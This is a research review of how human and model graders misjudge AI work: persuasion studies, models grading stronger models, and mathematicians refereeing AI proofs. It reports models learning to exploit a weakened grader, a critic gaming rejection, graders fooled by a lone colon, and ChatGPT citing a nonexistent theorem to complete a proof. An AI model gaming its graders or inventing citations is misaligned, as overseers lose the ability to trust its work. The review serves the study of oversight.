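Kenton and colleagues also widened the gap by weakening the grader. When they prevented it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the model learned to exploit it sooner. This is direct evidence against the idea that false acceptance fades as the gap widens, at least when the model trains on the grader's verdicts. However, the grader was frozen, so it couldn't learn from being fooled the way a person might. The gap was also modest compared with the one the two-part argument is about.

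As a remedy, they also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it when the grader rejected the solution. With critiques limited to about 100 words, accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near there. Without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won on almost all questions, which means the grader rejected nearly everything, including correct solutions. The grader passed wrong answers when training rewarded approval and failed right ones when training rewarded rejection, and how far the model was ahead had little to do with which error the grader made.

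### What persuasion about opinions shows

Models have also become very good at persuasion in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for positions on British policy in live text conversations. The models moved opinions roughly four to six points further on a 100-point scale than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. In a separate test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to a children's charity by about 21 pence per person out of a possible pound, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

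These persuasion results provide little direct evidence about grading. Policy positions have no answer key, so a change of mind can't be classed as a correct or false acceptance. The people in the conversations weren't looking for errors, and the researchers had told the models to persuade them. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, whereas a grader's verdict goes into the score the same day, before such an effect would fade.

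The number of claims the models made helps explain their advantage. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers held the models to human speed and message length, the claims fell to about 12 and the models did no better than coached debaters. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which would leave about 23 seconds to check each of 37 claims. Graders with three minutes to judge a page of invented statistics have a similar shortage of time.

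Many of the same researchers had earlier tested 19 models on 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and training and prompting mattered more than model size. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. That fits selection for approval better than it fits a simple growth in ability.

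*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study for questions that do have right answers. People took a quiz with two options per question while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them argued for one option. Quiz takers chose Claude's option 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. If graders accepted right and wrong answers at these rates, the crossing point would be 80%. For the human persuaders it would be 70%, because people followed them less often in both cases. A more persuasive model therefore has to be right more often before its graders begin to underrate it.

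After confidently resisting one of Claude's wrong answers, the quiz takers followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Over the ten questions, though, their agreement with Claude fell clearly only when it was arguing for the wrong answer. If graders instead trusted all of a model's answers less after catching a mistake, they would also reject more of its correct work.

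## Language models grading stronger language models

Training a model on a grader's verdicts can make its mistakes harder to catch at any capability gap, so experiments that use such training can't isolate the gap's effect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoided this problem by having fifteen existing models grade one another. They also separated the difficulty of a problem from the strength of the model answering it, two factors that usually change together.

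Fourteen of the fifteen models were open, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. They worked on 4,444 problems with known answers, about half of them in mathematics and the rest mostly multiple-choice questions that test knowledge or reasoning. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, then graded samples of all fifteen models' answers, including its own, without seeing the answer key. The samples contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers where possible, and the graders wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

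Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the fifteen models solved it, and a model's strength by how often it solved problems overall. Harder problems mainly raised the false rejection rate, while stronger answering models mainly raised the false acceptance rate.

### Graders reject what they cannot solve

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that the false rejection rate in this experiment was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. False acceptance showed no clear trend with difficulty, except that two graders that reason at length before answering made fewer of these errors on easier problems.

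The graders' written reasoning suggests why they rejected so much correct work on hard problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, although their instructions didn't ask them to. The grader in Chen and colleagues' model works in much the same way. When a grader's own solution was wrong, it rejected correct answers.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball into hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob draws from six balls, two of them in the color Alice moved, and drawing either of those two restores the match, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A model with only three billion parameters got this right. GPT-4o, grading it, correctly counted six possible draws and two favorable ones,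 but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o was by far the stronger of the two models, so even a grader that is stronger overall can reject correct work if it gets the particular problem wrong.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions across a large sample of its verdicts. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections. Such mistakes are therefore a major cause, but they leave most of the false rejections unexplained, although GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some.

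What a grader learned in training can affect its grades even when it has an answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the keys to factual questions with different answers. Model graders often failed to follow the new key when it conflicted with what they had learned. Many of the replacements were implausible, so this was partly reasonable, but a grader that rejects a false key might also reject a true one that conflicts with its training.

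On questions with few options, a grader that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the grader always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own, which is half of the wrong answers if the model's mistakes are evenly spread. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why their graders did worse than a coin toss on the hardest reasoning questions.

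### Strong models make fewer obvious mistakes

To isolate the effect of the answering model's strength, Zhou and colleagues measured false acceptance only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and false rejection only on problems that every model had got right at least once. On these problems, graders accepted far more wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. They also rejected slightly fewer of the strong models' correct answers.

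The clearest example is the grader Qwen2.5-72B. In mathematics, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes that are easy to spot. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, elementary mathematical slips and missing conclusions, and the combined rate of these errors fell as the answering models got stronger. The remaining errors were more often false steps early in otherwise consistent arguments.

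Qwen2.5-72B's grading of two wrong answers to the same problem shows the difference. Paul and Jesse each pick a random number from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the problem asks for the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which gives 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the case with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated GPT-4o's false claim that both numbers must be odd, and accepted the answer.

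So Qwen2.5-72B could solve this problem, but didn't when it read a tidy wrong solution. Perhaps the contradiction in the weak model's answer prompted it to do the calculation. This is an important exception to the idea that a grader solves every problem and compares answers, because it shows that a grader can accept a wrong answer to a problem it is able to solve. When Zhou and colleagues instructed the same grader to solve each problem before grading, it still accepted wrong answers more often when they came from stronger models.

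Using a stronger model as the grader didn't reliably fix either problem. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they were almost equally accurate as graders. On the easiest problems, two models that could each solve nearly all of them differed by about ten points in grading accuracy.

### When problems and models get harder together

The two-part argument attributes false rejection to the model's lead over its grader. In this experiment, harder problems raised false rejection, but a stronger model alone did not.

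Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the weak model's wrong answers and 83% of the strong model's. Suppose it also rejected 10% of the weak model's correct answers and 5% of the strong model's. (These rejection rates are invented, but they move in the direction that Zhou and colleagues found.) The crossing point, the accuracy at which the two kinds of error cancel out, would then rise from 76% to 94%. The grader would overestimate the weak model by 11 points if that model were right half the time, and the strong model by about 4 points if it were right 90% of the time. The bias would stay positive even though the strong model makes few mistakes, because the grader accepts so many more of them.

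If the strong model is just as successful on problems so hard for the grader that the grader rejects 49% of correct answers, the crossing point drops to 63% and the grader underestimates the model by about 36 points. A bias this large requires a model that solves nearly all of the problems its grader finds hardest. None of the fifteen models could have done this relative to all the others, since the hardest problems were by definition those that most of them failed. But the argument is about this situation, and people do give more capable models harder work.

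The shared problem sets also limit what we can learn from the experiment about strong models. To keep difficulty constant, Zhou and colleagues measured false rejection only on problems that even the weakest model had sometimes solved. This was the right way to separate the two causes, but it excluded every problem that only the strong models could solve. If some correct work looks strange to weaker graders, it is most likely to appear in solutions to those problems.

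The result still changes what an evaluator should look for. On the evidence here, many false rejections happen because the grader got a different answer, and an evaluator can estimate that risk in advance by giving the grader the same problems to solve. The risk would be hard to predict before the work exists if graders rejected correct work because it looked unfamiliar, but nothing in the experiment required that explanation.

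### A newer test with software fixes

Most of these models came out in 2024 or 2025, and much better graders exist now. Zhou and colleagues found the same two patterns with Qwen3-235B, the largest model they tried, and with the two graders that reason at length. The closest later test is *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), whose graders included the far more recent GPT-6 Sol. They judged software fixes written by AI agents of varying ability, and a fix counted as correct if it passed a set of tests.

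GPT-6 Sol, the newest grader, accepted 36.7% of the failing fixes on average, compared with 58.9% for a Gemini model and 60.6% for GPT-5 mini. But all three tended to accept a larger share of failing fixes from agents with higher success rates. For each grader, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the false acceptance rate for its work was between 0.85 and 0.90, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

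Another possible explanation is that the tests were wrong, and some of the strongest agents' "failures" were good fixes that the graders were right to accept. To check this, the researchers had another model review a sample of the disputed fixes. Its verdicts differed from the test results about as often for strong agents as for weak ones, and adjusting the error rates for these differences barely changed the pattern, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. But the reviewer was also a model, so it could have missed faults in the tests that only showed up with the best agents' work.

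### Graders favour reasoning like their own

A grader is more likely to accept a wrong answer that it might have produced itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how 37 models graded their own answers, answers from the same family of models, and answers from other families, on nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

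Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the text of two models' solutions was. Models with more similar solutions accepted more of each other's wrong answers, even when the models came from different families.

Similar strength might explain some of this, since two strong models could write similar solutions and also make errors that are hard to catch. *Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses this problem using questions about medical images. Six models each graded every wrong answer from all six, without knowing which model had written it. After adjusting for how lenient each grader was and how convincing each model's errors were, every grader was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors.

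Some of the 83% false acceptance rate from the earlier experiment may therefore come from the grader's resemblance to the strong model, since both belong to Alibaba's Qwen series. Resemblance can't explain all of it, because Zhou and colleagues found the same rise with nearly all of their graders.

Resemblance could also support the two-part argument. If a model's reasoning became less like its grader's as the model pulled ahead, the grader would lose one reason to accept the model's mistakes. False acceptance might then fall when the gap is very large, even though it rises over the range these studies cover. None of them includes a gap large enough to test this.

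Training models to reason strengthened their preference for their own work. In the two Qwen families where Lu and colleagues could compare models before and after such training, the training reduced false rejections when models graded themselves but increased false acceptances. It also made the same models more useful as graders of other families. A grader that works differently from the model it grades is therefore a better choice for catching errors. Adding graders helps less if they share blind spots. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which 4.7% of the answers that pass five successive checks are wrong, compared with 0.2% if the checks failed independently.

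Lu and colleagues found that grading improved results most in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where a checker can often test a solution without having to find it first. Grading helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### Some graders mostly reject

The graders in these experiments were language models with general instructions to judge correctness. Gupta and Joshi's survey shows that other kinds of grader can be heavily biased in the opposite direction. It covers the checkers that developers use to reward models during training, which may be fixed rules, sets of tests or other models. The table applies the earlier formulas to the error rates of three checkers of mathematics answers.

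| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Crossing point | Bias if the model is right 50% of the time | Bias if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 67% | +9 points | −11 points |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 5% | −19 points | −35 points |
| Fixed rules that compare the answer with a key | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | −5 points | −9 points |

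The language model grader would overestimate a mediocre model and underestimate a good one. The other two graders would underestimate both, so their underestimate would only grow as the model improved.

AceMath-7B-RM's figures come from a test whose wrong answers were created by artificial corruption. Real mistakes by a capable model are probably harder to catch, so the grader's false acceptance rate could be well above 2.0% in practice.

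According to Gupta and Joshi, the direction of a grader's error depends on what it checks and who built it. Fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because an answer may be written in a form the rules don't cover, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models mostly err by accepting wrong answers, though there are exceptions, such as Claude Opus when it graded without an answer key in the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues.

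Language models also accept wrong responses that aren't plausible, and some approve a lone colon. When the responses were single symbols or stock opening phrases, the average false acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Even a weak model can produce a colon, so these errors are weak evidence about the capability gap, but they would raise the measured score of any model that learned to exploit them.

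A grader's bias can change as a model trains against it. In one of the surveyed studies, models learned to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers. Under a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong grader showed no such trend. A panel of leading models judged which criteria were truly met, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the weak grader's verdicts clearly became less trustworthy as the model learned. Gupta and Joshi conclude that developers should measure a grader's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

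### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

If graders can't reliably judge whether an answer is right, evaluators could ask them the easier question of which of two answers came from the more capable model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries this on past models to get more use out of tests that have become too easy.

The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. For each period, they took the questions that the previous half-year's three best models had all answered correctly, and kept only the newer models' correct answers to them. One of those three older models served as the judge. It had to use these answers alone to help predict how well each newer model would do on harder questions that the judge never saw. The scores on the harder questions provided an independent check.

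In one method, the judge read a single answer and rated the ability of the model behind it from 1 to 10. In the other, it read two models' answers to the same question and picked the more capable model. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The mean squared error of the predictions was 1.01 for single ratings and 0.26 for comparisons. Guessing that every new model was as good as the average older one gave an error of 1.37, so single ratings were only a little better than that guess.

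An example from the study suggests why comparison worked better. Two models, one much more capable than the other, correctly answered a standard quantum mechanics question. When the judge rated the answers separately, it gave both a 6, because it based its rating largely on who could be expected to solve such a question. When it saw the answers together, it picked the more capable model's answer, whichever came first, because that model had derived the result while the other had recalled it.

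Turning these choices into a measure of ability takes one more step. The older models' abilities are known, so the researchers can see how often the judge prefers the better of two models at a given distance. Their formula makes the logarithm of the odds proportional to the difference in ability:

log(wins/losses) = k × (difference in ability)

Here k measures how sensitive the judge is. If the judge picks the better of two models 80% of the time when they are one unit apart, the odds are 4 to 1. A new model that beats an older one with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time, is then roughly two units better. The method can therefore place a new model above every earlier one.

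Comparison worked best in coding and cybersecurity. In coding, it also beat the simple assumption for all six closed models in the study (including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), whose reasoning was hidden. It was less dependable in science and mathematics, where it failed to beat that assumption in four of ten half-year periods.

The worst failure came when reasoning models appeared in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. By the study's estimates, the original GPT-4 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 are about 2.6 units apart in mathematics. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. The error for the reasoning models fell to 3.37 when their reasoning was hidden from the judges, though the drop could be due to chance. The length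 and unfamiliarity of the reasoning therefore explain at most part of the error.

This is the best evidence in these studies for the second half of the argument, since older judges underrated newer and much better models whose answers were all correct. It is harder to tell whether the cause was the size of the lead or the new style of model. In the later periods, the error of the comparisons did not grow as models moved further above the best older model, which suggests that the new style was the cause. But those leads were smaller, so the test can't rule out that a large enough lead causes the same failure. By the study's estimates, the best reasoning model of early 2025 was about 1.5 units above the best older model in mathematics, while the largest lead in the later periods was about 0.9.

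Asking more questions doesn't fix this kind of error, because a consistent bias doesn't average out. In mathematics in early 2026, the predictions got worse as the judge compared more answers.

Comparing answers avoids one source of false rejection because the judge never has to decide whether an answer is correct. The judge can skip that decision only because an independent check has already removed the wrong answers. Without that check, both answers might be wrong, and the judge could mistake a confident false derivation for a sign of ability. The method also needs older models whose ability on harder questions is known. In the quantum mechanics example, the better model's answer contained a small mathematical error, which the judge missed in both comparisons and in the separate rating.

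Safety reviewers also usually need information that a ranking doesn't provide. A reviewer who needs to know whether a plan for a weapon would work gains little from learning that the plan probably came from the more capable of two models.

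## Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs of research problems

Most graders in the experiments so far were weaker models or people with a few minutes per answer. Research mathematics allows a test with much better graders. When a mathematician has solved a problem but not yet published the solution, specialists in the same field can referee a model's attempt and compare it with the known proof. The known proof establishes whether the statement is true, so it independently rules out any attempt that argues for the opposite. Somebody still has to read a proof that takes a different route to judge whether it is sound.

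The First Proof project, run by mathematicians at several American universities, held three rounds of this kind in 2026. Its problems were close to the graders' level. Their contributors had needed from a few hours to several months to solve them. The better systems in the June round solved five or six of the ten problems.

### A first round without referees

In February the organisers posted ten lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem) and gave anyone a week to prove them. In the organisers' earlier tests, the best public models had proved two of them. OpenAI and Google then posted responses to all ten from their own systems. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six from Google's Aletheia appeared to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's six.

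The combined total remained unclear. Scientific American counted as many as eight problems solved at least partially, while Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, gives the total as at least six. The organisers had no funding and did no formal grading. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board, and the organisers found some nearly impossible to vet.

The proofs were hard to referee partly because of the kind of mistakes the models made. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had produced thousands of pages of garbage along with their successes. A model might overstate a published result it cited, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes.

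It was also hard to tell how much of each proof the model had found alone, because a referee can establish that a proof is correct without learning this. In a statement quoted in Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI said that it had run its model with "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful. Google's team said that no human had intervened.

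### Thirty referees and a journal's grades

In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the systems themselves and paid for proper refereeing. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages that another expert checked. The contributors also tried the problems on several strong public models, with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of them.

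The organisers then gave four systems 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check and improve each other's work.

Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the results. Two or three of them read each solution, which carried an animal name so that they couldn't tell which system had written it. They used four grades modelled on a journal's: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. Referees chose minor over major revisions for a proof with an error if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction. The editors combined the recommendations for each solution into one verdict, and the top two grades counted as a pass.

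| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering problem 6. The Momus team reported that technical faults corrupted some of its runs, so Momus's score may understate its ability.

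Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. On problem 5, about an equation with random noise, ProofCouncil found a new argument that, along the way, proved something slightly stronger than the human solution did, and all three referees called it essentially flawless. On problem 4, no system made substantial progress. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team says that on some unsolved problems the systems seemed to lack one unexpected idea, while on others they had the right approach but didn't get through all the details.

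None of the disagreements between referees that the editors describe affected whether a solution passed. One referee asked for minor revisions to ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1, and the other found it essentially flawless. On problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's answer needed major revisions or should be rejected. One referee placed ChatGPT's answer to problem 10 between the same two grades. This agreement is good evidence that the verdicts weren't arbitrary, although the referees weren't fully independent. They met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, but were expected to reach separate judgments.

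Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got "six or seven" of the ten basically right. By the editors' verdicts, ProofCouncil got six. Scientific American attributes the uncertainty to answers near the unclear boundary of "minor revisions". It may also come from Problem 6, which Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved, because ChatGPT did and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had answered nine problems, two more than in June. That implies a June score of seven, but the announcement doesn't mention any overturned verdict.

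### How sixteen passes became three

A benchmark built from the same solutions seems to contradict these results, because 13 of its 16 proofs are classed as flawed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use it to test automatic graders in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. Abouzaid co-authored both papers, and the referees' verdicts are the same in both. The results differ because of which proofs Barkallah and colleagues kept.

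On the First Proof organisers' advice, the researchers dropped one system whose proofs contained many errors. The numbers are consistent with that system being Momus. Dropping it left 29 proofs, of which 16 had passed and 13 had failed. The researchers then kept a proof only if every referee had found major problems with it or every referee had called it essentially flawless. All 13 failures met this condition, but only three of the passes did. The other 13 passes were excluded because at least one referee had wanted changes, often just better citations.

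So 55% of the three stronger systems' proofs passed in June, while only 19% of the proofs in the benchmark are correct. This difference matters to anyone who uses the benchmark to judge whether a grader is too generous. A grader that passes 10% of flawed proofs and fails 10% of correct ones would score the full set of 29 at 54%, one point too low, and the benchmark at 25%, six points too high.

The selection also removed most of the proofs that could show whether graders fail correct work because it looks strange. Many of the 13 missing passes were mathematically correct but badly explained or poorly credited. With only three correct proofs left, one wrong rejection would give a grader a 33% false rejection rate.

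### Errors without a bad smell

*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) explains why a flawed AI proof can be harder to catch than a flawed human one. Experienced mathematicians get a first impression of a proof before they check its steps, which Klowden and Tao call its "smell". A proof smells good if it gives the reader some insight into which part is crucial, what is new, and why the conclusion should follow. This works fairly well with human authors, because mathematicians with good intuition mostly write proofs whose errors are fixable, and those without it tend to leave enough surface problems to make a reader suspicious.

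When an AI writes a proof, how the proof looks no longer indicates how its author reasoned. Models learn to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so a proof can look flawless and still contain a mistake that a mathematician would have learned to avoid early in training. Klowden and Tao give the example of asserting that all odd numbers are prime.

The June solutions contain several errors of this kind. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof for problem 5, which asks whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. It correctly identified the key point of the argument, but settled it by citing a theorem as though it held everywhere. The theorem holds only almost everywhere, so it may fail on a set of cases with zero probability, and the whole difficulty lay in those cases. The editors note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

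On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. The rest of the proof follows easily from the invented result, so a reader who trusted the citation could have checked the remaining logic and found nothing wrong.

The referees caught both errors. They were specialists with two days set aside for the work, and on problem 4 they had Guth's own solution for comparison. A mathematician from another field with only an afternoon to read would have had a much harder time finding the errors.

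Human errors aren't always easy to notice either. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had posted them online and later corrected a specific lemma or theorem. In one case, the author found that the proof of a lemma was wrong and no longer knew whether the paper's main result was true. The people who knew the arguments best had missed these mistakes, so the difference between human and AI proofs is one of degree.

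Referees can also learn what a bad AI proof looks like. Reports on the June solutions repeatedly described proofs that were meticulous in the routine parts but gave very little detail in the hardest steps, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that the referees had noticed this unusual "texture". A referee who knows the pattern can go straight to the hardest step. This advantage may not last if developers train models to fill in that step convincingly.

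### Correct proofs that smelled bad

First impressions can also count against good work. Klowden and Tao observe that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with little checking but are very skeptical of surprising ones, even when every line turns out to be correct. They add that AI sometimes produces strange but technically correct proofs. If referees relied on first impressions alone, they would reject many such proofs.

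In June, a number of the AI proofs passed. One referee found the UCLA system's proof for problem 6 so technical and poorly motivated that it was difficult to check line by line, but still rated the mathematics essentially flawless. Another described ChatGPT's proof of the same result, which also received the top grade, as the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". On problem 7, the referees agreed that the UCLA system's solution wasn't fit to publish. It was far too long and used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees worked out what the word had to mean, found the argument correct and passed the solution.

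The grading rules helped, because the organisers told referees not to rate a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations were. Having time also helped, since some correct proofs were so clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them, and an ordinary journal referee might well have sent them back unread.

The rule protects only proofs that the referees can understand. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 is probably the closest the June round came to a false rejection. Both referees who recorded a recommendation thought the approach was correct. One added that only a limited number of experts could understand the answer as written, and that such an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it. The answer was given major revisions, which counted as a failure. The other referee had found concrete gaps, including a missing part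 of a definition, so the verdict looks fair. But a referee can easily mistake an unexplained step for a missing one, and the risk grows as proofs get harder to follow.

In its answer to problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but agreed that finding one would take substantial work. Rejecting the answer was correct under the usual standard, which treats a proof with an unproved step as incomplete even if the step is true. The rejection might still underestimate how much mathematics the system could do.

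### Automatic graders make both mistakes

Refereeing at this standard is expensive, so developers want software to do it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic proof grader built from Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google's *IMO-Bench*, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader received a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 public models, its average marks had a correlation with those of human experts of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

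A correlation this high doesn't show which way the grader is biased, because a grader that took ten points off every model would also correlate perfectly. When Luong and colleagues looked at individual solutions, they found mistakes in both directions. The grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was sometimes "overly punitive for unconventional yet correct solutions". Manheim predicted the second fault in human experts. The reference solution may have contributed to this harshness, since a grader given one correct method can mistake any departure from it for an error.

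Grading is harder without a reference solution. Luong and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 proofs into four grades, with roughly equal numbers in each. The best model agreed with the human grade 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The version of Gemini that had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad agreed 50% of the time. These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

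Barkallah and colleagues tested a more recent grader, GPT-5.5, on the First Proof solutions. When it read each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the errors the referees reported. The researchers then had the model rewrite each proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check each one separately. This raised the figure to 66%, and repeated checks raised it to 71%. A grader that misses some errors can still fail a flawed proof, because it needs to find only one serious error to do so.

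About a quarter of the grader's objections matched nothing in the referees' reports. The benchmark counts these as the grader's mistakes, which assumes that the referees listed every error. That is doubtful, because a referee who has found a fatal gap early in a proof has little reason to document every later error. Some of the unmatched objections may therefore have been right.

### Strange routes through Euclid

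Graders may fail more correct proofs in future if better models write stranger ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared the results with the proofs in Thomas Heath's English translation. The AI proofs had a recognisable style. In Claude Opus 4.6's proofs, about 40% of the citations were to definitions, postulates and other foundations, compared with 13% in Heath's. The model often rebuilt an argument from more basic material where a human would cite an established theorem.

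Of the two newer, stronger models, only one moved further from the human proofs than Opus. An automatic judge classed 25 to 29% of Opus's proofs as taking a genuinely different route, compared with 35% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The judge found no errors in either newer model's work. In this setting, greater ability didn't reliably make correct proofs look less like human ones, although Euclid's geometry leaves much less room for unusual proofs than research mathematics does.

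The study's judge flagged 29 of Opus's 1,395 proofs as wrong, and two human experts upheld 26 of those verdicts. The other three proofs were correct, so the judge wrongly rejected about 0.2% of the correct proofs, assuming the ones it passed were sound. Judging by how the totals changed after the review, two of the three followed Heath's route at a different level of detail and one took a new route. Three cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that unfamiliar approaches were not the main reason for the judge's mistakes.

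The low rate partly reflects the judge's instructions. Li and colleagues told it to presume a proof established its conclusion unless it found one of three listed kinds of defect. This made the judge less likely to reject correct proofs but more likely to pass flawed ones. The experts reread every proof the judge had flagged but only a sample of the different-route proofs it had passed, so the study could detect false rejections much more reliably than false acceptances.

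### Who rereads a rejected proof

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research at this level (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). Complete machine-checkable proofs accompanied 42% of the results, and human readers had to check the rest.

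The three withdrawn manuscripts were false acceptances, since OpenAI had thought them good enough to publish. These mistakes were found quickly because a published solution to a famous problem attracts readers who want to use or refute it. If the company had wrongly discarded three correct proofs before the release, nobody outside would have known they existed.

First Proof's June round is more open than most, because the organisers published every solution with its referee reports. Anyone could recheck any of the 22 failing verdicts. But each problem already has a human proof, and seven of the ten also have an AI proof that passed, so a specialist would gain little from spending days on a muddled attempt that might be correct.

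*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains that in the third round referees began scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and that a wrong solution could receive a negative score while a blank one received zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems and that its solutions to three of the other five passed. The penalty encourages systems to withhold doubtful proofs, so referees have fewer wrong ones to accept by mistake.

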